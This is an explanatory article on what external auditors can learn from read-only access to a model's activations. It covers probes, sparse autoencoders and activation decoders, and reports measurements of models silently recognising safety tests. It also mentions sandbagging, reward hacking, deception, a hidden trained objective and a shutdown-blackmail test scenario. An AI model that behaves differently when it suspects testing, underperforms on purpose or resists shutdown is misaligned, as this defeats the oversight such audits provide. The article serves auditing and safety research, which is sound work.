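# What auditors can conclude about a model with read-only activation access

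## What is read-only activation access?

Read-only activation access is permission to run text through an AI model and record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, but not to change those numbers, retrain the model or copy it. Those who request it are usually outside auditors from government institutes, research groups or specialist firms, who examine a company's model and report on whether the company's safety claims are true.

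Most auditors have had less access than this. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observed that in the publicly known outside audits of leading models, auditors had sent prompts and studied the replies, sometimes with a little documentation. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had already identified level of access as a general limitation of algorithmic audits, and Casper and colleagues explained in detail why outputs alone are not enough. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors choose prompts by rule of thumb and miss failures that need an unusual trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's replies to those prompts without fixing the faulty reasoning behind them. Casper and colleagues compare auditing from outputs alone to judging software without reading or modifying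 its source code.

Suppose a company tests whether its coding model will delete important files. The model recognises the scenario as a test and leaves the files alone for that reason, but writes nothing to show that it noticed. An auditor who sees only the output records a pass. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes a tool that translates activations into English, reports signs of unspoken recognition 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark of programming skill, and below 1% in real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. These percentages don't measure whether recognition changed what the model did.

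### How text becomes activations

A language model does arithmetic, so it first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's list draws in information from the tokens before it, goes through a round of multiplying and adding, and comes out slightly changed. Leaving out some detail, the step is

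*h*(new) = *h* + *f*(*h*, *c*; *W*)

where *h* is the token's list of numbers, *c* stands for the lists of the earlier tokens, *f* is the layer's arithmetic and *W* is the set of numbers that the arithmetic uses. After the last layer the model turns the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It adds that token to the text and goes round again. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a 2026 paper on what evidence from inside a model can support, uses a simple case: the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris".

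The numbers in *W* are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever text the model is given. The values of *h* and the intermediate results inside each layer are the activations, which the model computes afresh for every text. In a spreadsheet, the weights would be the constants in the formulas, and the activations would be the intermediate cells, which change whenever somebody types in new figures. The computer normally discards activations after using them, so an auditor can study them only if somebody saves them.

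Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, has about 405 billion weights in 126 layers, and each layer passes on 16,384 numbers per token. Saving these activations from every layer yields about two million numbers for a single token and two billion for a transcript of a thousand tokens. None of the numbers is labeled. Many models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before answering. They produce it token by token like any other output, so an auditor who has read only the chain of thought has not seen any activations.

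### The ladder of access

An auditor with access only to outputs can send the file-deletion test and read the reply. With read-only activation access, the auditor can also examine activations recorded while the model processes the test and writes its reply. These may contain a signal that correlates with test recognition, even when the reply doesn't mention it.

The next level of access lets the auditor overwrite activations while the model runs, so that the remaining layers compute from the altered values. The auditor could weaken the signal for "this is a test" and see whether the files remain intact. Auditors can read or overwrite activations without having their own copy of the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a programming library for specifying which internal values to read or replace, and a remote service that runs this code on machines hosting models such as Llama 3.1 405B.

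*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes gradients as the sensitivity of outputs to changes in inputs or parameters (also called weights). If *y* is the score for the command that deletes a file and *a* is one activation, the gradient ∂*y*/∂*a* is the rate at which *y* would change if *a* changed very slightly. Computing a gradient doesn't alter anything in the model, so a developer could include gradients in read-only access, but "read-only activation access" here covers only recorded activations.

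The top two rungs are readable weights and editable weights, and in practice they give an auditor the same access. With a copy of the weights and the code to run them, an auditor can compute every activation, overwrite any of them, take gradients and retrain the model on any data they have. On the lower rungs, the developer can enforce read-only access because the model runs on the developer's machines, but nothing in a file of weights can enforce it. RAND, an American research institute, describes an attacker who obtains the weights as having a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models with public weights, adds that nobody can recall weights after release and that fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) can bypass the safeguards built into them. A contract may still forbid an auditor to do any of this, but that barrier is legal rather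 than technical.

Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for an arrangement that lets an auditor run arbitrary processes on a model indirectly but not copy its parameters. An auditor's program could then inspect the weights without them leaving the developer's servers.

These levels of access do not have to come in this order. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which has let customers fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through an interface. These customers change the model's weights without seeing any of its activations.

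### What a read-only grant may contain

What an auditor can do with read-only access depends largely on who picks the inputs. An auditor who writes the prompts can build matched pairs, such as the same coding task with and without signs that it is a test, and compare the activations. An auditor who receives recordings from the developer's logs sees real use, which invented prompts imitate poorly. However, this auditor sees only the part the developer selected and cannot change a word in a prompt to see how the activations change.

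The developer may also release activations from all layers or only a few. Tlaie and Farrell are fairly optimistic about access to only a few layers and list several techniques that an evaluator could apply one layer at a time. Still, information that is easy to read in the middle of a model may be hard to find near the end, so failing to find it in one layer is weak evidence that it is absent from the others. The number of recordings also limits what an auditor can do. Anthropic's translation tool was trained on activations collected over a large amount of text, and an auditor with a few hundred recordings could not train anything like it.

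The developer also chooses whether to share raw activations or only scores computed from them. It might run its own probe (a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations) and share only the result, say 0.83 for "looks like a test". The auditor cannot tell from that score whether the probe detected the model recognizing a test or only the word "test" in the prompt, and cannot train a better probe. Charnock and colleagues make a similar distinction for safety filters, the separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They list seeing a filter's responses as one level of access, and inspecting and testing the filter directly as a deeper one.

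Finally, the grant of access has to specify which version of the model it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists production versions, which have all safeguards in place, separately from "helpful-only" versions, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Activations from one version are weak evidence about the other.

### Where published taxonomies draw the line

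Writers on auditing usually describe access in terms that Casper and colleagues took from software testing. Black-box access means inputs and outputs, white-box access means the full system, and grey-box access means anything in between. Casper and colleagues added "outside-the-box" access for context such as training data, source code and internal test results. Their definition of grey-box access includes "inner neuron activations", but their chart of techniques lists interpretability work, the study of a model's internal mechanisms, only under de facto white-box access and above. The chart's standard example of grey-box access is sampling probabilities.

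Charnock and colleagues come closest to separating read-only activation access from the ability to edit activations. They put observing activations under grey-box access, and viewing and changing them under white-box access, along with gradients. But their grey-box level also includes fine-tuning on custom data, so an auditor with all of it could retrain the model but not edit an activation.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the British defence think tank RUSI. They use Charnock and colleagues' three access levels (AL1 to AL3) and separate reading a model's internals from writing to them, so that they can rate the security risks of each. The separation is useful, but their read category includes weights as well as activations. At AL3 the auditor can read all the weights, and if that means getting a copy, the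 auditor also has everything needed for writing. Brundage and colleagues classify activation access by amount, with "some activation patterns" counting as grey-box and full activations as white-box. They class custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, along with documents and logs.

| | Recording activations | Changing activations | Reading weights | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Grey-box | De facto white-box or white-box | De facto white-box (no copying) or white-box | De facto white-box or white-box |
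| Charnock and colleagues | Grey-box | White-box | Not listed separately | Grey-box on custom data; white-box with a custom training objective |
| Hurel and colleagues | AL2 for selected activations; AL3 for all | AL3 | AL3 | AL2 |
| Brundage and colleagues | Grey-box for some; white-box for all | Not listed separately | White-box | Outside-the-box |

Other papers use these labels even more loosely. Tlaie and Farrell discuss steering, which adds or removes a chosen direction in the activations, under grey-box headings. Yet Tlaie also co-wrote the later paper that classifies changing activations as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for logs, prompts and records of tool use, and includes no model internals. An audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" could therefore come from someone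 who retrained the model or from someone who never saw an activation. Casper and colleagues concluded that readers need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the results. Because the labels are so inconsistent, the report has to list the auditor's permissions.

### Five kinds of safety claim

The statement "The model passed the file-deletion test" only describes some recorded replies. A company, a regulator and a customer may each take it as a broader claim about the model, and those broader claims need different evidence.

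A presence claim is a claim that a model represents or does something on the inputs examined. For the test-recognising model, one might be that the activations on these 500 test prompts contain a signal that separates tests from ordinary work. One well-checked example can establish a modest presence claim, but the claim does not extend to inputs that weren't examined.

A causal claim is the stronger claim that an internal state produces a behaviour, for example that the model spared the files because it recognised the test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* distinguishes the evidence for association from the evidence for causation. A probe that scores 92% on fresh examples gives evidence of association, while manipulating the internal state gives interventional evidence. In the notation of causal inference, recordings let an auditor estimate P(files spared | recognition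 signal present), the share of cases with the signal in which the files survive. The causal claim concerns P(files spared | do(remove the signal)), the share of cases in which the files would survive if someone removed the signal. These can differ, for instance if the features that make a scenario look like a test also make deletion look pointless.

Companies and regulators most want absence claims, which are claims that a model lacks a harmful trait, including on inputs nobody tried. An example is "This model does not behave worse when it takes a situation to be real." *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) rates behavioural evidence as sufficient to show that a capability is present but insufficient to show that a hidden objective or deception is absent. A model that reliably hides a trait during testing leaves the same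 behavioural record as a model that never had it, so further passes cannot distinguish them.

A ceiling claim sets a limit on what a model can do, even under pressure. For example, an auditor might want to claim that the model cannot break into a well-defended network even after skilled prompting and extra training. This requires an upper bound on the model's ability, but the best score from trying a hundred methods is only a lower bound. Brundage and colleagues likewise note that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst possible. If the test-recognising model deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging, even the measured scores are too low.

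An identity claim is the claim that the model examined is the model in use. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have swapped in weaker or numerically compressed models at busy times without notice, and that updates during an evaluation have invalidated earlier results. They propose statistical signatures, which are patterns an auditor could check for in both the audited model and the deployed one. Without such a check, an auditor might correctly find that recognition does not affect one version's behaviour while customers use a version fine-tuned a week later, in which it does.

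## How does an auditor turn activations into evidence?

An auditor needs a tool to interpret recorded activations. The simplest is a linear probe, which auditors use to answer one question chosen in advance, such as whether the model is treating a prompt as a test. Sparse autoencoders split activations into thousands of parts, and people then have to work out what each part represents. Activation decoders are language models trained to describe activations in plain English.

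### Fitting a probe

To find out whether the coding model recognises tests, an auditor starts with contrasting prompts, such as 500 matched pairs of coding tasks. They run all 1,000 prompts through the model and record the activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over several tokens. Each prompt now has a list of numbers, *h*, and a label, *y*, which is 1 for a test and 0 for ordinary work.

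Fitting the probe means finding a list of numbers *w*, as long as *h*, and a single number *b*, so that the score

*s* = *w*·*h* + *b*

is high for tests and low for ordinary work. To compute *w*·*h*, the auditor multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in *w* and adds up the results. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far *h* lies along it.

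The quickest way to find *w* is the difference-of-means method, which subtracts the average activation for the ordinary prompts, *μ*₀, from the average for the test prompts, *μ*₁. Setting *b* = −*w*·(*μ*₁ + *μ*₀)/2 makes the score zero halfway between the two averages. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for tests and (1, 1) for ordinary work. Then *w* is (2, 0) and *b* is −4. A new activation of (2.5, 7) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 7 − 4 = 1, which puts it on the test side.

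Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used directions for "being tested" that came from subtracting activations in this way. One prompt stated that the model was being tested, and a matched prompt did not. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a difference-of-means direction for reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. The researchers computed it from simple synthetic code examples, then looked for the internet texts that scored highest on it. These included a passage about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, which suggests that the direction represents something broader than the code examples.

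Logistic regression takes more computation. It converts the score into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

over the training prompts, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Unlike the difference of means, logistic regression takes account of how much each number varies within the two sets, so it can discount one that differs on average but is very noisy. The extra flexibility can also mislead. With activations as long as Llama 3.1 405B's and only 1,000 prompts, logistic regression can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if somebody assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Researchers usually add a penalty for large values in *w*, and they judge the probe on prompts left out of the fitting.

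The last step is to choose a threshold above which the probe raises a flag. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They fitted the probes on one set of prompts, chose thresholds on a second and measured errors on a third. Unlike the first two sets, the third included much longer prompts and known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). Existing types of probe trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, which a test on held-out short prompts would not have shown.

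To train a probe, an auditor needs only recorded activations and trustworthy labels, not gradients, a copy of the weights or permission to change anything. A few hundred recordings from one layer can be enough. Running the trained probe takes very little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway.

### What the probe has learned to detect

A probe learns whatever best separates its two sets of training prompts, which may not be the property the auditor wants to measure. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, showed this for test recognition in Llama 3.1 8B. The standard approach trains a probe to separate benchmark questions from messages that users sent to a chatbot. These differ in format as well as purpose, since benchmark questions are often multiple choice. Devbunova trained a probe this way, then used another language model to rewrite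 ordinary user requests in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose and format, made this mistake far less often.

| Share classed as tests | Benchmark questions | Conversational stand-ins for tests | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
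| Probe trained on all four | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe mostly detects benchmark formatting. The second probe's results are encouraging, but its test was easier because the held-out prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, while the standard probe was tested on two new sources. The conversational "tests" were also just opening lines from a dialogue dataset, so a probe could learn to recognise that dataset without detecting anything about being tested. An auditor of the coding model would do better to write tests that look like casual requests and ordinary tasks that look like benchmarks, then check the probe on new sources of both.

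The wording of the contrasting prompts matters too. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes for deception. They gave Google's Gemma 2 9B a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling it to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They supplied the same factual statement as the model's reply under both prompts, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the...", and trained the probe to tell which prompt the model had received. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true. Because the model never composed a lie itself, the "deceptive" label shows only that it was told to deceive.

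Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes, varying the prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens they used. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Layer explained 2.7%, although they compared only three layers, and the facts explained 2.5%. In the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, prompt choice explained a similar share, 71.0%.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. On one set of lies told under pressure, the probe with the default prompts scored 0.374, so it ranked the honest reply as more deceptive in most pairs. Using prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the score to 0.697. Across ten test sets, the default probe averaged 0.689 and the best single probe 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set raised the average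 to 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the results, so that figure is an upper bound.

By contrast, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. An auditor who reports only same-dataset scores could badly overstate how well a probe will catch kinds of deception missing from its training data. The auditor should state which prompts and labels were used to train the probe, because "deception probe" could describe any of these 2,000 probes.

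### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a developer gives an auditor recorded activations from 100,000 real conversations, and the model is deceptive in 1 of every 1,000. The auditor's probe catches 90% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It flags 90 of the 100 deceptive conversations, but also 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flags are correct.

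If *q* is the share of cases that are bad, *t* the share of bad cases that the detector catches and *f* the share of good cases that it wrongly flags, then

P(bad | flag) = *tq* / (*tq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

Here the share of flags that are correct is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 0.083. On a test set in which half the cases are bad, 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct. This is why results on balanced test sets can look much better than results in use. Rarity is less of a problem for detecting test recognition when the auditor is looking at tests. If a model recognised 16% of them, the rate that Anthropic's tool reported for destructive coding actions, about 94% of the flags from a detector with these error rates would be correct.

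The auditor can raise the share of correct flags above 8% by checking every flagged conversation a second way, perhaps by having a person read it. Suppose the second check also catches 90% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. It would leave 81 deceptive conversations and about 10 honest ones flagged, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the two checks together would miss 19 deceptive conversations, up from 10 with the probe alone.

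In practice, the two tools' mistakes may well be related. Natarajan and colleagues note that deception probes often flag fiction and role-play. A second tool with the same weakness might clear only half of the 999 false alarms, which would raise the share of correct flags only to 14%. The auditor could also use a stricter threshold. If it cut the catch rate to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, about 41% of flags would be right before any second check.

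Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model that reads the prompt. The probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total in one version, to the language model. The combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using the language model every time. An auditor looking for something very rare would also want to recheck the highest scores, since a few false alarms there could outnumber the real cases.

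These figures assume that the auditor knows the detector's error rates. One false alarm among 100 honest examples suggests a false-alarm rate of 1%, but is also compatible with a true rate of 5%. At 5%, fewer than 2% of the flags in this example would be right. To estimate the rate precisely, the auditor needs thousands of examples known to be honest.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. Reading the numbers in an activation one at a time doesn't help either, because each one helps represent many different things. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model represents more features than an activation has numbers, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these features by rewriting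 each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

In its basic form the network first computes a long list of feature strengths, *f* = ReLU(*Ah* + *a*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activation as *ĥ* = *Df* + *d*, where each column of *D* is one direction in the dictionary. Training adjusts *A*, *a*, *D* and *d* to minimise

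‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and so pushes most features to zero. A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

This formula doesn't reward features for making sense to people, and after training the features have only numbers. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "test scenario". Researchers can then check how well the label predicts when the feature will be active on other texts. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a label can pass this check because it describes something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature represents, and it may then fail on new data. For example, a feature labelled "test scenario" could be another detector of multiple-choice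 formatting.

The dictionary can also have gaps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on general text and applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading system. The autoencoder had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

An auditor can train a sparse autoencoder on recorded activations alone, but needs a great many of them, plus the matching text to label the autoencoder's features. Recording one layer of Llama 3.1 405B over 100 million tokens would take about 3.3 terabytes at two bytes per number. If the developer supplies a finished autoencoder instead, the auditor should ask for the texts behind each label, because the label is somebody else's interpretation of them.

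### Decoders that answer in words

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Just after the oracle's second layer, the researchers scale a recorded activation to the size of the oracle's own activation at each placeholder and add the two. This changes activations only in the oracle, so access to the audited model is still read-only.

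The training data consisted of about a million examples with known answers. They included questions about instructions given to the model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded activations. Training took 10 hours of computing on a single high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

Oracles often guess wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest the answer. Simple rewording moved the scores of oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues by up to 10% in either direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that text inversion also makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and answer from that. If it reconstructs the file-deletion scenario and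 works out that it looks like a test, its answer is not evidence that the coding model noticed.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, do without the question. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a short English description *z*. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

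‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Before this stage, the researchers train both models on summaries written by Claude. In early experiments without that step, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

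The fraction of variance explained measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. A score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. They take about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing the activation at every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

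### How far to trust a description

A description can be false even when the activation is reconstructed well from it. Šekrst and Geld argue that the description only has to carry enough information to identify the activation, which a false sentence can do. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one publicly released autoencoder, using its reconstructor as the judge. Descriptions of the right activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed one claim in each description to mention something absent from the conversation. The original scored higher than the altered version only 60.2% of the time.

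That second result comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The experiment also treated the autoencoder's original descriptions as true, although such descriptions often contain errors. Even so, the contrast with 320 out of 320 is large. These claims were about the conversation, so anyone can check them against the transcript, but an auditor has no such check for a claim that the model believes it is being tested.

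Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because themes and recurring claims were more accurate than isolated details. To test the readings of evaluation awareness, they made test prompts more realistic, and the measured rate of recognition fell or stayed about the same. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would behave in the same way. The objection is fair, and Devbunova found the same confusion in probes.

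The measured rate also depends on how researchers count. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if a grading model found recognition of a test in any of the 50 descriptions. Sampling more tokens could raise the rate but not lower it. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers advise using the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

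Training a natural language autoencoder for longer doesn't necessarily make it more useful to an auditor. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested autoencoders trained for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on tasks that resemble auditing. All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, some fell, including the score for revealing the historical period of a text, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Rewarding true claims in a short final stage made the descriptions more accurate, but applying that reward throughout training made them vague.

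The choice of layer seems to matter more for decoders than it did for the probes. Bazzani and Mossing's basic autoencoder, trained on layer 24, revealed some hidden words better when they gave it activations from earlier layers. In the audit of the model that exploited its grading system, autoencoders trained on activations from just before the model's midpoint described the grading flaws as flaws, while those trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model did not, though they often mentioned specific quirks. Bazzani and Mossing got better results on hidden words by feeding in activations from 28 layers at once, which an auditor could do only if the developer released that many.

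### Who has to build the decoder

The verbalizer and reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder both start as copies of the audited model, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one being read. Karvonen and colleagues also built their oracles from the audited model or the version it was fine-tuned from. An auditor without the weights can't build either kind of decoder. The developer can't hand one over either, because the verbalizer or oracle is a modified copy of the weights the developer is trying to protect. A read-only auditor therefore has to use a decoder that the developer builds and hosts.

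An auditor may be able to avoid this by building the decoder from a different model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes an adapter, a small network that converts one model's activations into inputs for another. The researchers could train it on stored activations without keeping the audited model in memory. Decoders built from a different model performed about as well as those built from the audited model itself. Earlier experiments in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had given worse and inconsistent results when one model decoded another's activations. The newer method trains a separate adapter for each model and layer, which may explain the difference.

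In principle, this makes a copy of the audited model unnecessary, but the evidence doesn't yet cover what auditors most need. The researchers used passages of at most 64 tokens and asked about their content, such as a person's profession, which an auditor could learn by reading the passage. They did not test whether such a decoder can reveal information that the audited model leaves out of its output. Training the decoder also took about 1.4 million examples, far more than a small set of recordings would provide.

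A developer might instead offer a decoder built for an earlier version of the model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this kind of reuse with the released autoencoders for four open models. The autoencoders reconstructed activations from lightly fine-tuned versions of the Qwen and Gemma models about as well as those from the originals. On fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, the fraction of variance explained fell by an average of 0.31 for prompts related to the fine-tuning and 0.08 for neutral prompts. The autoencoder was unusable on a Qwen model after heavy further training on code. An auditor should therefore ask for the reconstruction score on the exact version under audit, using prompts related to whatever the developer changed.

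The auditor also has to trust that the developer hasn't trained or filtered the decoder to leave things out. To check, the auditor can include recordings with known answers, such as those from prompts that tell the coding model it is in a test, and see whether the decoder's descriptions mention the test. The auditor can also build a probe without the developer's help and run it on the same recordings. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) notes that Anthropic used both probes and a decoder to look for unspoken test recognition in its model Claude Mythos Preview. If the probe and decoder disagree about a transcript, at least one of them is wrong. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both respond to the format of the prompt.

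## What have readings of activations revealed about models?

Most published measurements concern whether models detect that they are being tested without saying so, and most come from Anthropic, which built the models it measured. Its figures range from about 7% to 43%, largely because they count different things. Researchers have also found internal signs that models detect when they are cheating or inventing results. In one experiment, automated auditors with an activation decoder uncovered an objective that other researchers had trained a model to hide, but in fewer than one in five runs.

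### How often models notice a test without mentioning it

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, counts signs of test recognition in the model's activations and in its written responses. The data came from automated audits, in which other AI models invent situations and converse with the model under test. The researchers discarded transcripts whose set-up mentioned testing or monitoring. For each remaining turn, they decoded a single activation into a text description. This activation came from the token just before the model begins its reply, where it often stores information about what it will write. A grading model then checked the description for signs of test recognition, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". The researchers also had the model's written responses graded for explicit mentions of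 a test.

The model appeared to recognise a test in 7.6% of turns. The evidence was ambiguous in 9.4%, and there was no sign of recognition in the other 83.0%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page of notes on the system card, splits the 7.6% into 6.5% where only the decoder showed recognition, 0.8% where only the text did, and 0.3% where both did. Apollo Research cites the 6.5% and 0.8% figures to argue that outside evaluators need access to activations.

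These figures are shares of turns. Unspoken recognition appeared at least once in 28.7% of conversations and in a majority of full investigations, which can include several conversations, although Anthropic notes that some investigations end with a debrief that discusses evaluation openly. An auditor could therefore report a rate of 7% or of more than half from the same recordings, depending on whether they count turns or investigations.

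To measure how often the decoder raises false alarms, the researchers ran it on 465 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding assistant, Claude Code. It flagged seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. If the false-alarm rate were the same in the audits, about 96% of the audit flags would be right. But routine coding has little in common with conversations about shutdown or weapons, and Anthropic acknowledges that false flags could be more common in high-stakes real use. If the false-alarm rate were 3%, about 40% of the audit flags would be wrong.

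The 6.5% figure probably leaves out many cases. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the decoder showed recognition in only about a quarter of those. Some of the other mentions may have been ambiguous, and the model may also have recognised the test only while writing, after the one token that the researchers decoded.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also mislead. Comments on being tested were about 30% more frequent in Mythos Preview than in the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and a change in their phrasing than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

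Anthropic also ran a probe for test recognition, whose results correlated only weakly with the decoder's. The company is more confident in the transcripts that both methods flagged. In one, the model was playing a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but the decoder described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". The agreement between the probe and the decoder supports a presence claim about this transcript. However, the scenario was plainly artificial, and the model may have represented it that way without thinking it was in a test.

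Recognition was especially common in scenarios about shutdown, acting with great autonomy when the stakes were high, and discovering unethical or dangerous information. The model's alignment scores in these scenarios were not obviously different from its scores in others. That is mildly reassuring, but the scenarios differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how the model would have behaved if it hadn't noticed.

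### What the 16% and 43% figures count

The 16% that Apollo Research quotes next to the Mythos Preview figures comes from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. It is the share of whole transcripts in which at least one of 50 randomly sampled tokens showed recognition of a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this share for seven safety tests and nine ability tests. The share exceeded 5% on ten of the sixteen, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

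They chose 5% as the cut-off because the decoder had flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. With only 50 of those sessions, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. The 16% rate for destructive coding is therefore less impressive than it looks beside the rate of under 1% in real chats, since ordinary coding sessions are the closer comparison. As a harder control, the researchers also included real traffic that had been flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards. Recognition was low but not zero across all the real traffic.

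Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%. This agreement shows that the grader can tell whether a description mentions a test, but it doesn't show that the description is true.

In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down, however, signs that the model recognized the test appeared in fewer transcripts when researchers used the decoder than when they read the text. The model's remark about a test takes up a small part of a long reply, so a sample of 50 random tokens will often miss it. But even the decoder's descriptions of tokens right next to the remark showed no sign of recognition. The researchers conclude that the decoder probably underestimated recognition in this test.

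What counts as recognition also varies between tests. On SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, the decoder showed recognition in 26% of problems, and one description that counted was "Consistent with swebench task format". A model may recognise a famous benchmark by its format without suspecting that anyone is checking its behaviour. In the file-deletion test, an auditor would want to know whether the model suspected it was being checked.

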